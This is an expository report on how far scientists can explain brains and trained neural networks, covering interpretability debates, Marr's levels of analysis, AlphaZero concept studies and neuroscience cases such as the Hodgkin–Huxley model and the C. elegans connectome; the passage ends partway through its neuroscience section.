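# Limits of scientific understanding of brains and trained neural networks, and what follows from them

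## The argument and the background it needs

Scientists can describe the parts of a brain or a large artificial neural network (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) in great detail, but they cannot explain how the parts together produce most of what the whole does. People draw different conclusions from this gap about what AI systems can do, whether they understand anything, and whether companies should release them. An argument from incomplete explanation is any inference from "we cannot fully explain how this system works" to a conclusion about what the system can do, what it is, or how people may use it.

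A short public exchange contains both the argument and a common answer to it. On 30 May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, by video at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, a conference of the International Telecommunication Union. OpenAI had just begun to train its next model after GPT-4. Thompson said that, in an interview the year before, Altman had said he would worry much less about AI if people could see what was happening inside a model, down to a single neuron. Thompson asked whether OpenAI had solved that problem.

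"We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman said, referring to research that tries to explain the internal workings of neural networks. He was excited about some of the work but saw nothing close to a solution, and he thought that understanding models' internal workings better could help companies make and verify safety claims. Thompson asked, if OpenAI did not understand what was happening, "isn't that an argument to not keep releasing new, more powerful models?" Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but people could still tell that Thompson was able to follow rules and could ask him to explain his opinions. Altman added that there were other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's models was "extremely well characterized".

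The wording comes from Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a machine-made transcript that renders ChatGPT as "Chat2BT" at one point, so some other words may also be wrong. A press report from the following week, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024), has the same key sentences in a different order. Its headline goes further than Altman did, since he said he lacked knowledge of what single neurons do but claimed to know a good deal about the system's behaviour. He made a similar distinction that month in an interview with Harvard Magazine (2024), saying that people can understand these systems "in important ways" but doubting that knowing exactly what every artificial neuron does was the right quest.

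All this is old by the field's standards, but people still make the same admission. On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen (2026) wrote in their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, of the people who build the leading models: "They don't know exactly how it thinks — or what it's truly capable of". They report that every frontier lab now has a team working to find out what its own AI is doing. The quoted sentence combines two kinds of ignorance, about how a system works and about what it can do. Much of the dispute is over whether you can have one without the other.

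### Neurons, units and weights

A neuron is a cell that signals by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. The fibre meets other cells at junctions called synapses, which usually have a tiny gap. When the pulse arrives, the sending cell releases chemicals into the gap, making the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience. Neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of such changes.

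The usual figure for the number of neurons in a human brain, 86 billion, is less certain than people tend to suppose. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Alain Goriely (2024) compared the studies behind such numbers and concluded that nobody can properly justify the usual figure. The estimates range from 61 to 99 billion.

An artificial neural network borrows the outline of this arrangement and little of the biology. Its basic element is the unit, or artificial neuron, which is a small piece of arithmetic. The unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function f:

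output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit might have two inputs, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and a constant of −0.3. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the total is 0.8 − 0.3, so the output is 0.5. If both inputs are 1, the total and the output are both zero. The negative weight acts roughly like a synapse that makes the neighbouring neuron less likely to fire. A network has many such units, usually arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The weights, of which a large language model has billions, determine how strongly each unit influences others.

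Training is the procedure that sets them. Suppose that, for the inputs 1 and 0, the little unit above ought to have put out 1 instead of 0.5. Count the error as the square of the shortfall, which is 0.25. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The rate is −1 for the first weight, −1 for the constant, and 0 for the second weight, since its input was zero and it played no part. Now move each number a small step in the direction that reduces the error, say by a tenth of its rate:

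new weight = old weight − 0.1 × (rate of change of the error)

The first weight goes from 0.8 to 0.9 and the constant from −0.3 to −0.2, which completes one step of training. The unit now outputs 0.7, and the error has dropped from 0.25 to 0.09. In a network with many layers, a method called backpropagation works out all the rates together, starting from the output and going back one layer at a time, and the computer repeats the training step over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, the examples are mostly passages of text, and the task is to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Later rounds of training favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the network is called a trained network.

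### What the makers write

The makers of a network choose its training recipe: the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the data, the objective that defines an error, and the rule for changing the weights. Nobody decides what any particular weight is for. Training produces the solution, the method by which the finished network gets from a question to an answer, as a very long list of unlabeled numbers.

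Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes much the same division of labour in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that he and his colleagues can set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the general training algorithm, but the mechanisms inside the model emerge from these ingredients and "our understanding of them is poor". He compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but not the exact shape of the branches. When such a system summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake after getting a hundred similar cases right. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, similarly told VandeHei and Allen last month that, compared with ordinary software, you are "sort of growing it".

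Older AI programs were different in this respect, as with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant and roughly what changing it would do. Campaigners wrote the page to accompany a book against building superhuman AI, and they have an interest in making the contrast stark. But the contrast is real enough, because engineers put numbers into Deep Blue for purposes they had in mind.

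None of the ignorance about trained networks comes from a lack of access, and here the comparison with brains already needs some care. The makers of a network can read off every weight, and every intermediate value in every calculation, as often as they like. No neuroscientist can do anything of the kind with a living human brain. What the makers lack is a mechanistic explanation, an account of the parts of the system, what each does, and how together they produce a given behaviour. (How much of such an account one needs before the word "understand" applies is itself a matter of dispute.)

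### The form of the argument

Arguments from incomplete explanation turn up in newspaper columns, in parliamentary evidence and in a good many conversations about chatbots, rarely with all their steps on show. Written out, most of them look like this:

1. Nobody can say by what mechanism system S produces behaviour B.
2. A claim of kind K about S has a justification only if somebody knows that mechanism.
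3. So the claim has no justification.

The logic is fine. Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, so any disagreement has to be about the premises.

A few people have challenged Premise 1. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI models. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, conceded when pressed that it was. A more serious challenge comes from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that the individual units of language models are far more readable than his own earlier work had suggested. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural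 Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda is not persuaded and thinks Cammarata's standard for a unit with a single meaning is too loose. Even if Cammarata is right, a list of what each unit responds to would not explain how the units combine to produce an answer.

Whether premise 1 is true also depends on which behaviour B is. Researchers know part of the mechanism for some narrow behaviours. Amodei describes a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Dallas triggers activity representing Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. But he says Anthropic had found only a small number of such pathways and expected there to be millions. Premise 1 is true for most of what a large model does, as Altman conceded on screen in Geneva.

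The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 2, which we cannot judge until we specify K. For example, you need only water and a clock to justify the claim that an electric kettle boils a litre of water in three minutes. But to justify the claim that it heats the water by passing a current through a coil, you have to know something about what is inside the kettle, because that is what the claim describes. So premise 2 is false for the first claim and true for the second, even though I am equally ignorant of kettles in both cases.

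Premise 2 can also be read more or less strictly, as requiring an account of every unit or only of the main steps. People who use the argument seldom say which they mean. Thompson did not say in Geneva, and Altman answered the strict version.

People have drawn four conclusions from the gap, each with its own K.

- *We cannot say that the system has the capability*, meaning success at a stated range of tasks, under stated conditions, at a stated rate. A model passes a set of law examinations, for example, and a critic objects that nobody may credit it with any skill at legal problems until someone can show how it reached its answers.
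- *We cannot deny that the system understands.* Someone remarks that a chatbot which has just explained a joke was only predicting words, and a friend replies that, since nobody knows what went on inside it, nobody is in a position to say so.
- *We cannot call the system safe.* Thompson's question in Geneva is an example.
- *We cannot build intelligence before we understand the brain.* On this view, engineers who cannot explain how a child learns to talk have no business promising a machine that thinks.

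The conclusions about capability and understanding are an odd pair, because the gap is a reason to withhold credit from a machine in the first and a reason not to withhold it in the second. A person could hold both, but would then have to say that a model may well understand the law even though nobody can say that it is any good at legal problems. Amodei makes a more cautious point, similar to the second, when he writes that opacity inhibits our ability to judge whether AI systems are, or might one day be, sentient. His point is about feeling rather than understanding, and he leaves the judgement open.

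He is more definite about safety. He argues that because researchers cannot see the mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour, and so they struggle to rule it out. This still does not answer Thompson's question. That nobody has shown the model is safe is a claim about evidence. To conclude from it that OpenAI should not release the model, you also need a premise about how much risk is acceptable and who has to show what before a release.

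The conclusion about building intelligence does not fit the three lines as they stand. The other conclusions are about the unexplained system itself, a trained network. In this one, the unexplained system is the brain, but the claim is about a machine that somebody hopes to build. Our ignorance of the brain is relevant to that claim only if engineers must explain how nature does something before they can build their own version, so the conclusion depends mostly on that extra premise.

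## What it means to understand a brain or a trained network

People who say that nobody understands the brain, or ChatGPT, seldom say what would count as understanding it. At least five standards are in use. A person may claim to understand a system because she can make one, predict what it will do, repair it, state the steps by which it works, or describe it briefly without leaving out anything important. A good mechanic meets all five for a bicycle. With brains and trained networks, someone can meet some of these standards without meeting the others, so two people who agree on every fact about a network can still disagree on whether anyone understands it.

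### Making, predicting and repairing

Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write that they undeniably understand such code and teach it to students. Yet neither they nor anyone they know can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, although they can read every weight. They understand the training recipe, which is very useful because people can alter it and use it on new problems, while the weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already does. But people can know how to produce something and know almost nothing about how it works, just as parents can produce a child with a working brain without having heard of neurons.

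Predicting what a trained network will do does not require understanding it. Someone can copy its weights to a second computer, give the copy the same inputs and random numbers, and predict whatever the original will do without learning how it works. Weather forecasting is a less artificial example. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes work from 2021 in which Weyn and colleagues trained networks to forecast four variables, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, over the whole globe. The networks received two earlier sets of the same readings and some information on terrain and sunlight. An ensemble of 32 of them did only slightly worse than standard forecasting models. Someone could learn from these forecasts that tomorrow will be cold without learning why.

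The standard also fails in the other direction, because a system can be understood and still be hard to predict. Physicists have the complete equations of motion for a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hung from the end of another, but nobody can forecast its swings for long.

Some philosophers, including Chirimuuta, see a trade-off in neuroscience between how accurately a computational model predicts and how much understanding it gives. Crook and Kaestner accept that a single model may get harder to understand as it predicts better, but deny that using complex models will in general stop us from understanding the brain. I think they are right, at least to the extent that a model we can inspect at every point is easier to experiment on than a brain.

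Repair is a better test, because it requires somebody to find out what is wrong. Yuri Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined his fellow biologists at work on a broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. It had about a hundred components. The biologists would get funds for a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the contents by shape and colour. Then they would remove the parts one at a time. A lucky researcher would find a wire whose loss stops the music, and trace it to a long extendable metal object, which he would name the Most Important Component. A graduate student elsewhere would find that some radios play without it but need a graphite object instead, and the two camps would quarrel until somebody discovered a switch that determines which of the two the radio uses. (The reader who has owned a radio will have recognised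 the aerials some time ago.)

The biologists would end up with a catalogue of the radio's parts, their connections, and what happens when each part is missing. This would let them mend some radios. For example, if a cylinder that is red in working radios is black in the broken one and smells of burnt paint, they can replace it. But if several tunable parts were out of adjustment, nothing in their appearance or connections would show it. Lazebnik thought the biologists would be very unlikely to fix such a radio, while an engineer or a trained repairman almost certainly would. He attributed the difference to language. Engineers have standard diagrams with quantities attached, from which they can calculate what the parts should do together, whereas biologists had arrows between the names of proteins.

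This was a thought experiment, though Kording and Eric Jonas later tried something similar on a microprocessor. The radio example shows that being able to repair one fault is weak evidence of being able to repair another. Someone can find a burnt cylinder by its smell and replace it, but fixing a mistuned radio requires knowing what each part contributes and how much. A trained network consists almost entirely of tunable parts, so most of its faults are like the mistuned radio's. Its makers usually correct them by training it further on examples of what it got wrong, which is a little like turning all the knobs until the music sounds right. This often works without anyone knowing which weights were at fault.

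### The level in the middle

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of what Lazebnik's biologists lack. In 1982 he distinguished three levels at which one can study any information-processing system. The computational level covers the system's task, including what it computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the steps it performs on them. The implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

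Suppose you want to beat a traditional chess program, written by people in ordinary code, and you have the full list of instructions it runs on the processor. It would help to know how many moves ahead the program searches. If it searches three moves ahead, you can set a trap that closes on the fourth. The search depth is a fact about the algorithm. You can't infer it from the task of picking a move that helps the program win, since programs that search to any depth can play chess. You could work it out from the instructions, but you have to do that work before you can use the answer. You might find the depth sooner by testing the program on well-chosen positions.

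To state a system's algorithm, you have to get the steps right as well as the answers. If two children are asked to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, one might add them in order, while the other notices that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and multiplies 101 by 50. Both get 5,050. An account on which both children add in order predicts both answers but is wrong about how the second child got there. You could discover the error by timing them on the sum up to a million, which the second child would finish much sooner.

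Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two kinds of faithfulness for explanations of networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate stages also match the network's activity, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. They think researchers know essentially everything, in formal terms, about a network's implementation level, and that the missing knowledge is about higher levels.

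### The dispute over "known mechanism"

Not everyone agrees that our understanding is incomplete. In May 2026, *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) criticized the habit of saying that nobody knows how these systems work. The researchers call this mysterianism, the idea that the human mind cannot be understood, and consider its extension to engineered systems "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that people know the networks' mechanistic structure because people designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They accept that networks behave in ways nobody can predict or control, but say the same is true of pendulums and databases, which experts understand. In their view, "understanding" has no technical meaning in such claims and is used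 to help sell artificial intelligence by making it mysterious.

Complaints about mysterianism predate today's chatbots. In his 2016 workshop talk *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Tal Yarkoni used the word for the common claim that we still understand little about the representations in biological or artificial networks. The claim surprised him because the people making it demonstrably understood an enormous amount about the systems they studied. It also troubled him because, if true, it gave little reason to hope that understanding would improve. He suggested that researchers study architecture and algorithms instead of asking what information a network contains.

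The label "mysterian" fits some of its targets poorly. In the strict sense, a mysterian holds that we cannot understand the mind. Altman and Amodei say that nobody yet understands most of what happens in a large model, and both have people working on it. Guest and colleagues have more of a case on the commercial point. "We don't know how it works" can be a modest scientific statement or a way to build excitement for a product, and listeners often can't tell which.

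But the main claim is about knowledge. Even if we know everything Guest and colleagues say we know, their list covers only two of Marr's three levels. Structure belongs to the bottom level, purpose and target function belong to the top, and the middle level, the algorithm, is missing. Our knowledge of the top level is also less secure than it looks, because a network may not compute the function it was trained to approximate. The two functions have to agree fairly well on the training examples, but they can differ elsewhere, much as a pupil can pass every test with a rule that works only for the kind of question the teacher sets.

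Guest and colleagues have an answer in the form of a test case. A typical unit in a network does nearly the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a method that statisticians have long used to estimate, for example, the chance that a patient has a disease. It adds up weighted inputs and a constant, as in any unit, and then squeezes the total z into the range between 0 and 1:

s(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

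A sigmoid unit in a neural network outputs nearly 1 when its total input is large and positive, nearly 0 when it is large and negative, and 0.5 when it is zero. People generally agree that we understand one such unit, and some ask why we should stop understanding when there are thousands.

Three units are enough to see why. A staircase lamp has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and it is on when exactly one switch is up. The inputs x₁ and x₂ represent the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down, and any output above 0.5 counts as "lamp on". No choice of weights lets a single unit do this. With both switches down, the total is just the constant b, so b must be negative. With one switch up, the total must be positive, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above zero. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is therefore also above zero. The total with both switches up is w₁ + w₂ + b, which must then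 be greater than −b. Since −b is positive, the lamp stays on when it should be off.

With three units it is easy. Two of them look at the switches and the third looks at those two:

A = s(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)
B = s(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)
lamp = s(20A − 20B − 10)

A comes out near 1 if at least one switch is up, and B only if both are. The lamp is on when A is and B isn't. So the network works by the rule "at least one, but not both". Now change some of the numbers:

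A = s(20x₁ − 20x₂ − 10)
B = s(−20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)
lamp = s(20A + 20B − 10)

In the second network, A is near 1 only if the first switch alone is up, and B only if the second alone is. The rule is now "this one alone, or that one alone". The two networks have the same kind of unit, arrangement, purpose, target function and answers. Their algorithms differ because the middle units stand for different things and the last unit combines them differently, so they fail differently. If B breaks and always gives 0, the first network leaves the lamp on when both switches are up, and the second leaves it off when only the second switch is up.

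Guest and colleagues could answer that the weights are also known, and that they determine which network it is. This answer works for a network with nine weights, since anybody can work out its rule with a pencil. When there are billions of weights, they still determine the algorithm, but as with the chess program, nobody has worked out what it is. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, grants that a language model is "just statistics" but compares this to saying that rivers are just water, which tells you almost nothing about any given river.

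Neuroscientists faced the problem of relating single units to whole networks before chatbots existed. *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* uses simple networks based on the control of eye movements to argue that the units between input and output carry only "bits and scraps of signals", and that explaining a real neural network cell by cell is futile. It also argues that an elegant mathematical description of what a system does gives you very little idea of what to expect from the neurons in between. If this is right, neither the top level of Marr's scheme (what the system computes) nor the bottom level (its physical implementation) is enough to work out the middle level (the algorithm), in brains or in artificial networks.

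The disagreement is partly about the word "understand". In one reasonable sense, we understand networks as we understand the double pendulum, and no magic is involved. But many algorithms are compatible with a large network's units and its task, and Guest and colleagues have not shown that anyone knows which of them the network uses for most of what it does.

### How short can the description be?

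Perhaps nobody has worked out the algorithm because there is nothing short enough to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on a philosophical account that ties understanding to compression. On this account, you understand a set of observations if you have a shorter description from which you could reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a swinging pendulum's positions. They point out that brevity isn't sufficient, because a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording think brevity is necessary, at least so far, and doubt that trained networks or brains can be described briefly enough.

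Lillicrap and Kording begin by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, cannot lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules that does the same for Go, and attempts to distil the game into instructional books have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording argue that however many rules you write down, the ones you leave out still hold a lot of information about how to play better, so a simplified version of a strong player is a weak player. They estimate that there are perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games of Go. If each piece of advice ruled out half of the remaining games, eighteen pieces would narrow tic-tac-toe to a single game, while Go would need more than five thousand.

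A game can have a huge number of positions and still have a simple strategy, though. In Nim, players take turns to remove any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With a hundred piles of up to a thousand counters, there are about 10³⁰⁰ positions. Yet the perfect strategy is short: write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and leave an even number of ones in every column. This works because Nim has a regularity to exploit. Players have not found one in Go after centuries of looking, but nobody has proved that none exists.

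The argument is stronger for everyday knowledge than for games. Adults know many facts about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. People can't deduce these facts from anything else, so they must learn each one from the world, and they know similar facts about some 30,000 categories of object. A system that performs like a person must contain this information in some form, so a description of the system that is complete enough to work cannot be short. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress a network that classifies everyday photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were unreadable. Short models do exist where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps your eyes steady when you turn your head.

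You may object that a person can understand a dictionary without knowing its entries, which are long and arbitrary, because the method for finding a word is short. Lillicrap and Kording partly accept this, since they hope to divide a theory of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data. They place the principles in anatomy and learning rules, and advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. But there may also be compact principles in how a brain or network works after it has learned. Unlike a dictionary, which keeps its entries separate from the method for finding them, a trained network stores what it has learned and what it does with it in the same weights, and nobody knows what share of them encodes the method.

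Researchers disagree about how far people will be able to explain trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They call it a conjecture and say that explaining networks mechanistically is intractable without it. Gyges expects explanation to become harder, and sometimes impossible, as systems improve, because the only correct explanation of a system with nothing wasted is the whole system.

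Lillicrap and Kording think it is misleading to compare the brain to a gas. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict how a litre of air will behave, though nobody could list what each of its more than 10²² molecules is doing. This encourages many neuroscientists, since the brain might also have such quantities, at a level between the single cell and the whole person. But the atoms of a gas are all alike, and their past soon stops affecting how they behave, so an average over them loses only differences that don't matter. Each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth. Averaging over brain cells would therefore lose a good part of what the animal has learned.

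For artificial networks the hope of a physics has lately become more definite. In April 2026, fourteen researchers argued in Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, that such a theory is already emerging. They want to call it learning mechanics. The obstacle, they say, is complexity and not opacity, since everything about training is open to measurement. Their evidence comes from five lines of work:

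- simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can solve exactly;
- limiting cases, such as infinitely wide networks;
- simple empirical laws, such as those relating a network's error to its size;
- theories of the settings that engineers choose before training;
- patterns that recur across very different networks and data.

The work on settings has already produced a practical method. One setting is the learning rate, the size of the step in each round of training (a tenth in the single-unit example). The best rate normally shrinks as networks get wider, so a rate that suits a small network is too high for a large one. Yang and colleagues analysed what happens as width goes to infinity and found a way to scale a network's settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can now find that rate on a small network, which takes less computation, and use it on a large one.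 Simon and colleagues admit that the mathematics does not fully account for how well this works at realistic widths, and that theory still plays little part in everyday practice.

This theory partly answers Lillicrap and Kording. It is mostly about how networks learn, as they advised, and it shows that networks have something like temperatures, coarse quantities that obey simple laws. But you can know to three decimal places how often a network will mistake cats for dogs without knowing how it tells them apart. Simon and colleagues leave that question to interpretability, which they compare to biology, while comparing their own theory to physics. Any link between the two may lie in the recurring patterns. If different networks arrive at the same internal representations, a description of what they share could be simpler than a description of any one of them. Researchers have not settled how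 similar these representations are, and the answer depends on how they measure similarity.

### Understood by whom?

Understanding depends on the reader as well as on the description and the system. An engineer can easily read a circuit diagram that would baffle most biologists, and a description too long for any human might suit some other reader. Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that future AI systems could understand a trained network that people never will.

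Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He says so in an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks that tools, perhaps themselves AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* distinguishes between failing to see how a system works inside, which is Amodei's worry, and failing to understand what it produces, which is Krenn's. The second already happens in chess, where players trust their engines even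 when the moves make no sense to them, because the engines are plainly better than they are.

Researchers have also used chess to test whether people can catch up. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human examples. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) presented evidence that its network acquires human chess concepts as it trains. The researchers pointed out that even a faithful explanation of a network's decisions would be of limited use to us if its representations bore no resemblance to ours. Been Kim, who worked on that study, then looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero might have and people might lack.

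*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which Kim co-wrote, treats a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For each concept, the researchers looked for the sparsest list of numbers that met the conditions defining it, which covered sequences of moves as well as single positions. They kept a concept only if it held information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones, and if a second AI system that lacked the concept could learn it and use it. They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would continue the kingside attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row to regroup on the other wing, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

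The pupils were four of the best chess players in the world, according to the blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They solved some puzzles, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and tried again. All four got better at finding its moves. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because these ideas might lie in their "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

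Only four players took part, and one of them, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero from co-writing the earlier study of it. It is also unclear which standard of understanding the players met. They became better at predicting AlphaZero's choices, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the reasons for those choices, but nobody explained the concepts to them in words. Newsroom America reports the magazine's view that it is difficult to judge how complete their understanding was. The magazine also doubts that the method would carry over to science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and where researchers, unlike grandmasters, who need only to win, would hardly be satisfied with a method they could not fully explain to their peers.

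In the rest of this report, understanding is a matter of degree, and a claim to understand a system must specify a level and a behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording understand how to train a network that recognises cats, and they understand all of its arithmetic, but they hardly understand the steps by which it recognises a cat. Anthropic's researchers understand some of the steps by which one model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but very little of how it writes a poem.

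## What neuroscience can and cannot explain about the brain

Neuroscientists have explained a few things about the brain so well that students work through them as exercises. Most of the explanations concern single cells, as with the nerve impulse, and a few concern small circuits with one clear job, as with the fruit fly's sense of direction. These examples are a standard for judging larger projects that try to work out what a nervous system does from a map of it.

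### Two good explanations

An impulse depends on ions, which are electrically charged atoms. Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane keep sodium ions scarce inside the cell and potassium ions plentiful. At rest, the voltage inside is about 65 thousandths of a volt lower than outside. When signals from other cells raise the voltage far enough, channels in the membrane open and let sodium in. Sodium ions carry positive charge, so the voltage rises further and more channels open, until the inside is positive. Then the sodium channels shut, and potassium channels, which open more slowly, let potassium flow out, taking positive charge with it until the voltage has fallen again. Meanwhile, the impulse travels along the fibre as current spreads to the next stretch and sets off the same events there.

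Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked this out on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is wide enough to take a wire down the middle, and published the result in 1952. Their difficulty was that the voltage controls the channels while the current through the channels changes the voltage. They broke the circle with an electronic circuit that held the voltage at any value they chose and recorded the current needed to keep it there. By replacing sodium in the surrounding seawater, they could separate the sodium current from the potassium current. They then wrote an equation for the voltage V:

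C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is any current from outside. The other terms are the currents through the sodium channels, the potassium channels and a small leak. In each, g is how easily current flows when every channel is open, and E is the voltage at which the flow would stop. The quantities m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels are open. When the voltage rises, m increases quickly, while h decreases and n increases more slowly.

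Hodgkin and Huxley based their equation on measurements from a nerve fibre whose voltage was held fixed. They then used a hand-cranked calculator to work out what would happen if the voltage could change, and the equation produced an impulse. Its shape and threshold were about right, and its predicted speed was 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the real fibre. The equation can also be used to predict the effects of interfering with the fibre's parts. For instance, puffer fish poison blocks sodium channels, and a nerve exposed to it stops firing. Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what the channels were made of, and they warned that the equations' success was no evidence for the physical picture they had in mind. Other researchers later found the proteins that form the channels.

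Explanations of whole circuits are rarer. One of the best concerns how a fruit fly keeps track of the direction it is facing. A ring-shaped structure near the middle of its brain is divided into slices, and the neurons in each slice represent a direction. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched these neurons through a microscope while a fly, fixed in place, walked on a ball in front of a screen. One patch of the ring was active at a time, and it moved around the ring as the fly turned. It still tracked the fly's turns in the dark, though less accurately.

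The patch stays in one piece because active neurons excite their neighbours and, through other cells, inhibit the rest of the ring, so a second patch cannot survive. It moves because two other groups of neurons, one for each direction of turning, take signals from the ring and send them back one step further round. A left turn makes one group more active than the other, which shifts the patch. Landmarks correct the errors that build up. Two years later, Jayaraman and his colleagues tested this account by using light to switch on neurons at a spot they chose. The old patch disappeared, and the circuit maintained the new one.

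This explanation covers all three of Marr's levels: the task, the representation and steps, and the cells that carry them out. Theorists had proposed rings of this kind in the 1990s to explain rats' sense of direction, so researchers studying flies already had a possible explanation for what they found. The explanation does not cover why a fly decides to turn left.

### The worm

For most of the brain, nobody has a theory as definite as the ring, and some researchers have hoped to start from the wiring. A connectome is a map of every neuron in all or part of a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists published the first in 1986, for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* aimed to fill gaps in that map. According to its introduction, knowing the wiring is probably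 necessary for understanding what a nervous system does, but may not be sufficient.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the first half of this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons fire when light of a certain colour strikes them and contain a calcium-sensitive protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. Then they shone the light on one neuron every thirty seconds and watched the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, in 1,310 pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other by some route.

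The researchers simulated the same experiment to see what responses the wiring would predict. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from the genes each neuron expresses. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the agreement over all pairs was poor. On the usual scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the score was below 0, which is worse than guessing the average response every time. The agreement improved when the computer was allowed to choose the best strengths and signs for the existing wires, but it was still not good.

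Part of the trouble is that neurons also communicate without wires, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the wiring predicted the signals somewhat better. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron it isn't directly wired to. In the mutants, these responses shrank or vanished. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of this wireless signalling, which forms a dense network.

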